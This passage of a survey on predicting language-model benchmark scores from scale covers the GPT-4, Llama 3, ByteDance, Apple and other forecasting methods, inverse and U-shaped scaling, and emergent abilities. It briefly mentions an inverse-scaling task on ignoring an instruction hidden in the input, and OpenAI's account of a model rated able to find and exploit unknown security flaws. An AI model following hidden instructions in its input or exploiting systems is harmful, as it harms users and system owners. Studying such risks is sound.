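The paper's abstract gives the error as 0.05%, the smallest of these eight. Some of that precision must be luck, because stopping after one or two successes per problem leaves the measured score uncertain, probably by several percent, and no method could reliably come within 0.05% of it. The extrapolation was also short. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. OpenAI's forecast covered a factor of at least 1,000 in compute.

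Still, predictions with errors of 2% to 20% are useful when pass rates are this low. Hu and colleagues also predicted the average pass rate itself, which OpenAI had not done, and published enough detail for others to see where the method fails. It does not work for multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing among four options already scores 25%, and the noise in that score hides small improvements.

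Hu and colleagues tested their models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as dates in an odd format. On five of the eight, performance improved faster and faster as the models got larger, which the formula does not allow. On the other three, the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts at every question, which left too few data points to judge. The team could fit a curve to the results afterwards but did not try to predict them.

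A common explanation for sudden improvement is that a task needs several steps and the model has to get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that, if each step follows the formula, this would produce the opposite pattern, with progress slowing as the hardest step becomes the bottleneck. They suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one that works better in small models and another that improves faster and takes over in large ones. They say they tested this only superficially. If it is right, a forecaster could be wrong even with perfect measurements of small models, because those measurements would mostly reflect the mechanism that the large model no longer relies on.

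### Hindsight Neglect and trends that reverse

OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4 report that some capabilities "remain hard to predict", and took its example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger and their loss improves. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11.

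One of the winners was Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about whether a person was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. Each prompt starts with several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The examples are correct, but they also fit a simpler rule, that a bet was right if it paid off. In the final question, this rule gives the wrong answer.

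GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, so a forecaster extending their trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. Google researchers had already seen something similar in PaLM, their company's largest model, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell with size and then rose. Performance kept falling on four of the other tasks and rose throughout on one.

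Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the distractor, which here means judging the bet by its outcome, and so scores worse than chance. A large model can ignore the distractor and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative, and it provides no way to calculate the model size at which a trend will reverse. Their paper appeared a few months before GPT-4's release, so a well-informed forecaster might have suspected a reversal on Hindsight Neglect but would have had little basis for saying whether GPT-4 was large enough to show it.

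Performance can also improve with size and then decline, as McKenzie and colleagues found in another of the winning tasks, where the model has to ignore an instruction hidden in its input. They concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. OpenAI's HumanEval formula cannot represent any of these cases, because with positive constants it always predicts improvement.

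Some of these problems persist in larger models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes forecasting tasks on which more capable models do worse, with no recovery so far in the most advanced ones. It attributes this to overcommitment, in which models assign too much probability to one outcome. The result depends on the scoring rule. More capable models are more accurate on yes-or-no questions, but the same answers score worse under a rule that grades the whole range of outcomes the models consider possible. A developer could correctly predict one score and be wrong about whether the model had become a better forecaster.

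### What became of the plan to register predictions

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", citing safety as a reason, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The plan was more demanding than the HumanEval forecast, which covered one benchmark and which OpenAI registered only at some point before training ended.

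Later in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less confident about predicting the abilities of the next model, GPT-5. "Until we go train that model, it's like a fun guessing game," he told the *Financial Times* in an interview quoted by the AI writer Alan D. Thompson. He added that the company was trying to get better at such predictions for safety reasons.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, in February 2025. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), contains no capability forecast. OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities throughout training, on early post-trained versions and again on the final model, which is a way to notice abilities as they appear. In the announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was "still exploring" what the model could do.

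OpenAI was still forecasting performance when it released GPT-4.5. On the day of the release, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview that the company projects a new model's performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). He explained the model's name the same way, saying that its performance was what the trend from earlier models would predict for a 4.5. Chen gave no figures for the projection or for how closely the model matched it, so his statement is evidence that OpenAI makes such projections, but not of how accurate they are.

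OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the model's data and training in a few paragraphs, none of which contains a scaling forecast. The closest thing to an advance prediction was a public warning. OpenAI later recalled announcing in June 2025 that its models were approaching the level of biological capability it classes as High, and describing the safeguards it was preparing. In August, the month it released GPT-5, it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The warning was therefore useful for planning but hard to score as a forecast.

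The description of data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no scaling forecast either. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's published account, this rating came from tests of Astra itself. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that the model might have reached the level, and on 1 September, after more evaluations, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had.

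By then OpenAI was already using Astra internally, and had to strengthen its security while the work was under way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, prompted by early evidence about Astra and by a separate security incident. Many other Astra workloads stayed on hold until engineers could move them to better-protected systems. An accurate forecast would have let the company build those systems in advance. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had done smaller-scale training and evaluations, mainly to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. The announcement includes no numerical prediction for the large run.

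## Predicting benchmark scores in later model reports

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 series, shows a benchmark forecast for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The benchmark, ARC-Challenge, consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions from school tests. Unlike OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, Meta's predicted an ordinary score, the share of questions the model would answer correctly.

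### Meta's two-stage forecast for Llama 3

Meta forecasts benchmark accuracy in two stages. It first uses compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then converts that loss into an accuracy. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, so it is like pretraining loss but covers only the benchmark's correct answers. It improves before accuracy does. A small model may pick the right option no more often than chance and still give the text of the right answer slightly more probability than an even smaller model does.

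For the first stage, Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and found the best model size at each budget. It fitted a straight line to these models' losses on the correct ARC-Challenge answers, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and extended the line to the planned model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was 3,800 times the largest budget in the experiments.

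For the second stage, the team fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy, which is flat near chance accuracy, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The small models covered only part of this curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which took about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. This made the second extrapolation much shorter than the first. But Meta had trained Llama 2 on different data and with a different way of splitting text into tokens, so the forecast depends on a given loss on the correct answers corresponding to the same accuracy in both families.

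Meta calls its ARC-Challenge forecast "quite accurate" and reports that it "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but shows the error in a graph without giving a number. Meta published the forecast together with the result, and for only this benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether ARC-Challenge was a typical case or a favourable one.

The company used similar forecasts to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture of web text, code and mathematics, predicted how a large model trained on that mixture would perform, and then trained a larger model on the most promising candidate as a check. As with Inclusion AI's wind tunnel, this use requires less accuracy than predicting a score, because only the order of the candidates matters.

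### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in the score

The second stage can magnify an error from the first. Suppose that on a test with four options

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(20(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss on the correct answers and L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. (The 20, which sets the steepness, is invented.) Now suppose that a forecaster predicts a loss that is 0.02 too high.

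| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ + 0.10 | 33.9% | 37.6% | 3.7 |
| L₀ | 62.5% | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| L₀ − 0.10 | 91.1% | 93.8% | 2.7 |
| L₀ − 0.20 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 0.4 |

At the midpoint, the slope of the curve is 0.75 × 20/4, or 3.75, so an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the score by about 7.5 points. The Delphi team's forecasts of the loss on general text were off by about 0.02 on average, and a forecast of the loss on correct answers with the same error could miss the score by that much. Near the top of the curve, the same error barely changes the score, so a forecast for a model that scores close to 100% will look accurate even if the loss forecast behind it was mediocre.

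The forecaster also has to estimate L₀, and results from small models that are still guessing help little with this. If the estimate of L₀ is 0.02 too low and the predicted loss is 0.02 too high, the errors add up, and a forecaster who expects 62.5% would see a result of about 77%. The errors can also cancel, so the predicted score can be accurate even when both estimates are wrong.

### ByteDance's groups of similar questions

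A benchmark usually contains easy questions that small models already answer and hard ones that they always get wrong, and a single curve has to fit both. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company ByteDance instead made a separate forecast for each group of similar questions in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of data and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest.

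Each of the smaller models answered every question 100 times, which gave eight pass rates per question. A clustering program then put questions with similar pass rates into the same group. For each group the team fitted the formula

y(C) = g + (1 − g)e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is compute, y is the group's accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing. If the constant c is above zero, accuracy stays below 100% however much compute the developer uses. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 had neither g nor c. Both matter on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the full formula missed the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 0.5 points. Without c it missed by 4.1 points, and without g by 11.7.

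Grouping similar questions also brings the geometric mean of their pass rates closer to the ordinary average. This matters because OpenAI's forecast determined only the geometric mean. For pass rates of 0.90 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.09 and the ordinary average is 0.46, but for 0.32 and 0.28, both are 0.30 to two decimal places. Within a group, a forecaster can therefore estimate one average from the other with little loss of accuracy.

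The small models did not improve on some groups of questions, or improved in a way that the formula could not extrapolate. The team excluded these groups, which left 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. To predict the full benchmark score from the score on the remaining questions, the team fitted a curve relating the two scores in existing models. It found that, for many benchmarks, an outside model such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B could be used to fit this curve. The forecast of the full score can therefore use results from a finished model of about the target's size, as well as from the small runs.

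Xu and colleagues compared their method with four others on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge.

| Method | Mean error, in points | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar questions | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| One exponential curve from compute to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve from compute to pass rate | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| A power law with bends | 5.17 | 13.05 |
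| Two-stage forecast through the loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

This was a backtest, and the team compared five clustering programs by their errors on the 70-billion-parameter model, so that model's results influenced which version of the method looked best. The other four versions had average errors of 2.5 to 3.4 points, which may be closer to what a developer should expect when predicting scores that are still unknown. The method was also less accurate on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion parameters on each token. The average error over seven benchmarks was 3.1 points, and the largest was 8.1, on a set of short Python problems. For this test the team reused groups it had formed with ordinary models, which saved computation but probably made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

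The poor result for ByteDance's two-stage forecast is not direct evidence against Meta's, because ByteDance used the loss on general text rather than the loss on correct answers. The team found that general loss is an unreliable guide to scores. On a Chinese examination benchmark, smaller models could score higher than larger ones with the same training loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate scored lower than models with the same loss trained at a constant rate.

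### Apple's direct forecast

A direct forecast leaves out the loss and goes from compute to the score in a single formula. The most thorough test of a simple version is by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Its main formula is

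−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. It resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, but Apple's team took the logarithm of the average accuracy instead of averaging the logarithms, so its formula predicts the benchmark score itself.

On multiple-choice tests the team first corrects for guessing. It replaces Q with

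Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. To measure Q_random, the team trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and averaged their scores.

Suppose that a model scores 40% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and a model with 100 times as much compute scores 70% (the numbers are invented). The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.60, and their negative logarithms are 1.61 and 0.51, which makes α about 0.25. For a model with 6.7 times as much compute as the second, the formula gives a negative logarithm of 0.32, a corrected score of 0.73 and an accuracy of about 80%. For a model with 1,000 times as much compute as the second, the predicted accuracy is about 93%.

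The team chose this formula because it fitted the data. A plain power law for accuracy would predict that each addition of compute helps less than the one before, but on some benchmarks the gains first grew and then shrank. The logarithmic version can produce this S shape with only two constants. Its ceiling is 100%, but the team also offers a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions.

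To test the formula, the team fitted it to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger runs that it had held out. It excluded small models whose accuracy was less than five points above chance, because their scores were too noisy. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and LBPP, the errors were 1.7 and 1.5 points, but the LBPP score was so low that the error equalled 13% of it.

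The held-out runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, compared with a factor of at least 1,000 for GPT-4's coding forecast and 3,800 for Llama 3. Scores don't change much over such a small increase in compute. In the invented example, the score rises by about ten points, so a two-point error would be about a fifth of the change. The test therefore supports using the formula to plan the next, somewhat larger run, but it is weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger, where a small error in α could make the forecast much less accurate.

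Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, a power law with one bend. Its average error was 2.5 points, and it did better than the simple formula on six of the twelve benchmarks. The main reason to prefer the simple formula is therefore its consistency, more than its accuracy. Its error stayed low on most benchmarks when the team varied which runs it held out.

The gap between direct and two-stage forecasts was wider. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average. Two-stage forecasts that first predicted the loss on correct answers missed by 4.4 points with a straight line in the second stage and by 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. The team attributes the larger errors to mistakes that build up between the stages. On ARC-Challenge, the S-shaped version fitted the small runs better than the power law with a bend but predicted the larger runs worse.

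Apple's comparison is closer to Meta's method than ByteDance's comparison was, because it uses the loss on correct answers. But Apple fitted both stages to its own runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Meta could include much larger Llama 2 models when fitting the second stage. A developer with a strong older family of models may therefore benefit more from a two-stage method than Apple's results suggest.

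Two-stage forecasts are also harder to apply to benchmarks that aren't multiple choice. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed a "model ladder", a few smaller models whose results forecasters extrapolate to a larger one, using the loss on correct answers as an intermediate step. Krajewski and colleagues say it fits multiple-choice benchmarks well, but note that a programming problem has many correct solutions, so it is not obvious which loss to measure. Direct forecasts avoid this problem because they use only the benchmark scores.

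Developers often train a model on far more text than is optimal for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For this case the Apple team replaced compute with separate terms for model size N and training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

It fitted this version without the largest runs or those with the most text per parameter (160 tokens). The average error on these held-out runs was 1.8 points. Another version predicts how often at least one of several attempts at a HumanEval problem succeeds, with an average error of 2.8 points.

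### When the training data change

These formulas describe only the training recipe they were fitted to. Apple's main series of models was trained on a mixture containing 15% code and 10% mathematics. When the team trained a second series on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed smooth curves, but scores in mathematics and code stayed at chance. Given the compute of the C4 runs, the curve for the main mixture would have predicted mathematics scores that were far too high.

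Less drastic changes to the training data also affect scores. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on BIG-Bench Hard and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The researchers concluded that compute alone cannot predict a benchmark score. Their conclusion is too strong as an objection to Apple's method, which holds the data fixed. But developers often adjust the mixture between the small runs and the large one, and sometimes during the large run. Each adjustment would in principle require a new set of small runs.

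Ge and colleagues proposed a measure that could carry over from one mixture to another. Ordinary loss counts every token equally, while their program learns a weight for each token in 550 sample texts. The weights are set so that the weighted loss tracks a benchmark score as closely as possible across more than 50 public models. An S-shaped curve then converts the weighted loss into a score. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical miss of about three points. But the method requires the new model's own losses on the sample texts, so to make a forecast before training, a developer has to predict those losses first.

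### Learning from other developers' models

Few organisations can afford a long series of training runs, but anyone can download hundreds of finished models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used 77 of these models, from 21 families, instead of training their own. They could not compare the models on a common scale of compute, because some families gain much more ability than others from the same amount.

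The team therefore built a scale from eight common benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed between families. Ten times as much compute raised the measure by 0.52 in Llama 2 and by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta.

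The team predicted scores on a new task by fitting an S-shaped curve to the three combinations. It tested this method on tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, fitting the curve to models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and holding out stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, it lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many models under the original limit had already mastered them. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical prediction errors, in points out of 100.

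| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from benchmark combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

The errors are larger than ByteDance's or Apple's, but these tasks are harder to forecast because many of the models in the fit scored only slightly above chance. The team also registered its forecasts, which is unusual for outside researchers. It published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. One was Llama 3.1 405B, with about 450 times the compute of the largest model used to fit the curves for the two language tasks. The team reports that the curves extrapolated accurately and shows the new models on its graphs.

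The same approach worked on two agent benchmarks, which test whether models can complete tasks that take a series of actions. On AgentBench, predictions for the held-out models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, were typically off by 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, the prediction for GPT-4, the only held-out model, was off by 6 points. Three results are too few to show how well the method works in general, but they suggest that agent scores are related to scores on simpler benchmarks. Programming ability contributed heavily to both forecasts.

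The method requires the new model's scores on the eight simple benchmarks, which a developer doesn't have before training. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not carry over directly to pretraining. A developer could forecast the general-ability measure from compute within its own model family and put that forecast into the curve, but this two-stage forecast would carry the same risk of magnified errors. The registered test shows that one set of abilities can predict another in models nobody had seen, which is different from predicting a model's abilities from its compute budget.

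### Measuring small models on expert solutions

For benchmarks that are too hard for small models, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens at each point in an expert's written solution. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the solution's tokens better than a weaker model can. One measurement, for example, is whether the expert's actual token was among the model's five most probable ones. The measurements can give more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain. Ten measurements and eight weightings make 80 proxy metrics.

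The team tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an Ai2 model with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). For each of ten benchmarks, it chose a proxy metric, fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Their lower average error came mostly from avoiding the other two methods' large errors, which reached 13 points.

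This forecast applies to a single model during its training. It would help a developer decide whether to continue a run after about 6% of training, but it does not show that proxies from small models can predict a larger model's score. Patel and colleagues list that as an open question. The ten benchmarks were also ordinary multiple-choice tests, not the hard reasoning tasks that motivated the method.

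The proxies did work across model sizes when the team used them only to rank datasets. The team ranked 25 training text datasets using models with 4 to 90 million parameters, then checked the ranking against billion-parameter models. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute, the best proxy ordered over 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Ranking by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy to do as well. A developer can therefore have good reason to choose one dataset over another without knowing what score either will produce.

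### How far the forecasts reached

OpenAI and Meta both extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or more, and neither published a figure for its prediction error. All the average errors under three percentage points come from backtests. The errors that follow are also in percentage points.

| Developer or team | Target | Extrapolation factor in compute | Registered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 | Yes, privately | No figure |
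| Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3 405B on ARC-Challenge | 3,800 for the loss, about 50 for the curve from loss to accuracy | Not publicly | "Slightly" too low, no figure |
| ByteDance, Xu and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks | From eight smaller models | No, backtest | 1.55 on average, 2.68 at most |
| Apple, Krajewski and colleagues | Models of up to 17 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks | At most 6.7 | No, backtest | 2.0 on average, 5.6 on GSM8K |
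| Ruan and colleagues | Four emergent tasks, from the target's scores on other benchmarks | About 450 or more for Llama 3.1 405B | Yes for 20 newer models, publicly | Typically 6 to 11 on held-out models |
| Patel and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B on ten benchmarks, from its own early checkpoints | 18, within one run | No, backtest | 2.4 on average |

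## Why some abilities resist extrapolation

In the benchmark forecasts with small errors, the small models could already answer some of the questions. On other tasks, small models show no progress. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Then the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

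The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat trend can mislead experts. It tests whether a model can judge if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. They suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google's later model PaLM scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3, but it was trained with about eight times the compute.

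Wei and colleagues added that better data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for the jumps, which differ on whether a better measurement would make the ability predictable.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when every token is right, the probabilities of getting each token right multiply, as with the 50-token programs in the discussion of GPT-4. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, this gives the following results.

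| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right, out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises steadily, but the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with few questions makes the jump look even more sudden, because the lowest scores usually come out as zero.

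Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave partial credit for answers with some correct digits, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. That figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models whose errors fell smoothly, by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

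Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict score is usually the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even if it is closer than −2.591. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. On some tasks, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss had a kink that was hard to predict. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She said the abilities are still unpredictable because the *Mirage* paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump or when.

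Much of this dispute is about two separate questions, whether a model changes suddenly and whether its score can be predicted. The *Mirage* paper makes a good case that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. But a forecaster needs to predict the score at a particular model size, and a steep curve magnifies errors in that prediction. Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling and Meta's two-stage forecast, both described earlier, attempt the prediction that Wei asked for and show that it is sometimes possible, at least when the small models make measurable progress.

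### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong. The scoring program takes the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two options together | Right answer's share of the total | Result |
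|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 40% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 60% | Right |

The loss on the right answer falls at every step, from 3.91 to 3.22 to 2.12, while the model's answer changes from right to wrong and back to right. A wrong answer can also gain probability as the model improves. For example, a model that gets better at predicting that the answer is an organ will give more probability to every organ on the list.

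Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and its training compute within each family. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

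Using the Brier score did not restore predictability. This score is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so it changes gradually, and the *Mirage* paper had used it to remove jumps in the LaMDA models' performance. A metric can therefore remove a jump without making the results much easier to predict.

These correlations are for single questions. In a benchmark with hundreds of questions, part of the fluctuation cancels out, which is one reason Meta's forecast for ARC-Challenge could succeed without accounting separately for the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters might do better by also fitting scaling laws to the wrong answers.

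Loss can also mislead because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a yes-or-no task in which a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability. By the paper's formula, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has a loss of 0.47, while a less accurate model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a lower loss of 0.42. Forecasting accuracy from loss therefore works only if confidence and accuracy keep roughly the same relation as models grow.

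### Abilities that begin below a certain loss

Some abilities may really be absent until a model has become good enough at predicting text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Copies with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of model size.

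Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the beginning of training. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. All of them scored close to chance on these four benchmarks, so a team that had trained only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

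The team repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with gradual metrics to test whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible. The probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this may only mean the model has learned to be unsure. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% without reading the question gets a Brier score of 0.75, which is better than a model that guesses confidently would get. The team reports no check with gradual metrics for the mathematics problems, where the answer has to match exactly, so the scoring could still explain the flat part of those curves.

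If such a threshold exists, a developer could use a loss forecast to predict when the ability will appear. But the developer can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for this team's text and tokenizer, so another company could not use it for its own models. The rule that equal loss means equal ability has limits too. Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar rule in their work on small-scale experiments, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it holds across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, but only if the pretraining data stay the same.

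### How separate skills can add up to a smooth curve

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo summarise, to explain how the loss can fall so smoothly even if abilities switch on one at a time. Predicting text may consist of many separate skills, or quanta, and larger networks have room to learn more of them. A task that needs several particular skills becomes possible when a model has all of them.

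In a simplified case, each token needs one skill, and the skills are numbered from the most to the least often needed. Skill k is needed for a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens, so the first skill covers half of the tokens, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and all the shares add up to 1. If models learn the skills in this order, and a missing skill adds 1 to the loss on each token that needs it, then a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss of 1/(n + 1).

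| Skills learned | Reducible loss | Has skill 500? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | No |
| 99 | 0.01 | No |
| 499 | 0.002 | No |
| 500 | 0.001996 | Yes |
| 999 | 0.001 | Yes |

On logarithmic axes the loss is almost a straight line, even though every skill in the example is either present or absent. The line would be flatter, as real scaling laws are, if the shares fell more slowly from one skill to the next. Learning skill 500 lowers the loss by about four millionths, which nobody would notice, but a benchmark that tests only this skill would go from complete failure to success. If a problem needs skills 20, 90 and 500 together, the score stays at zero until the model has learned all three.

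A forecaster who knew a model's future loss exactly could work out how many skills the model would have. Predicting its benchmark score would also require knowing which skills the benchmark needs and where they come in the order the model learns them, and nobody has such a list for real language. A benchmark that draws on hundreds of different skills would be easier to predict, because its score would rise a little with each one.

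Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call the idea very interesting but consider it an open question whether language really divides into such units. They also mention a rival explanation by Caballero and colleagues, in which performance follows one power law up to some point and a different one after it. On that account too, measurements from before the break would not be enough to predict performance after it.

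### The same recipe with a different random start

Whether a model learns a skill can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training from hundreds of random starts for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

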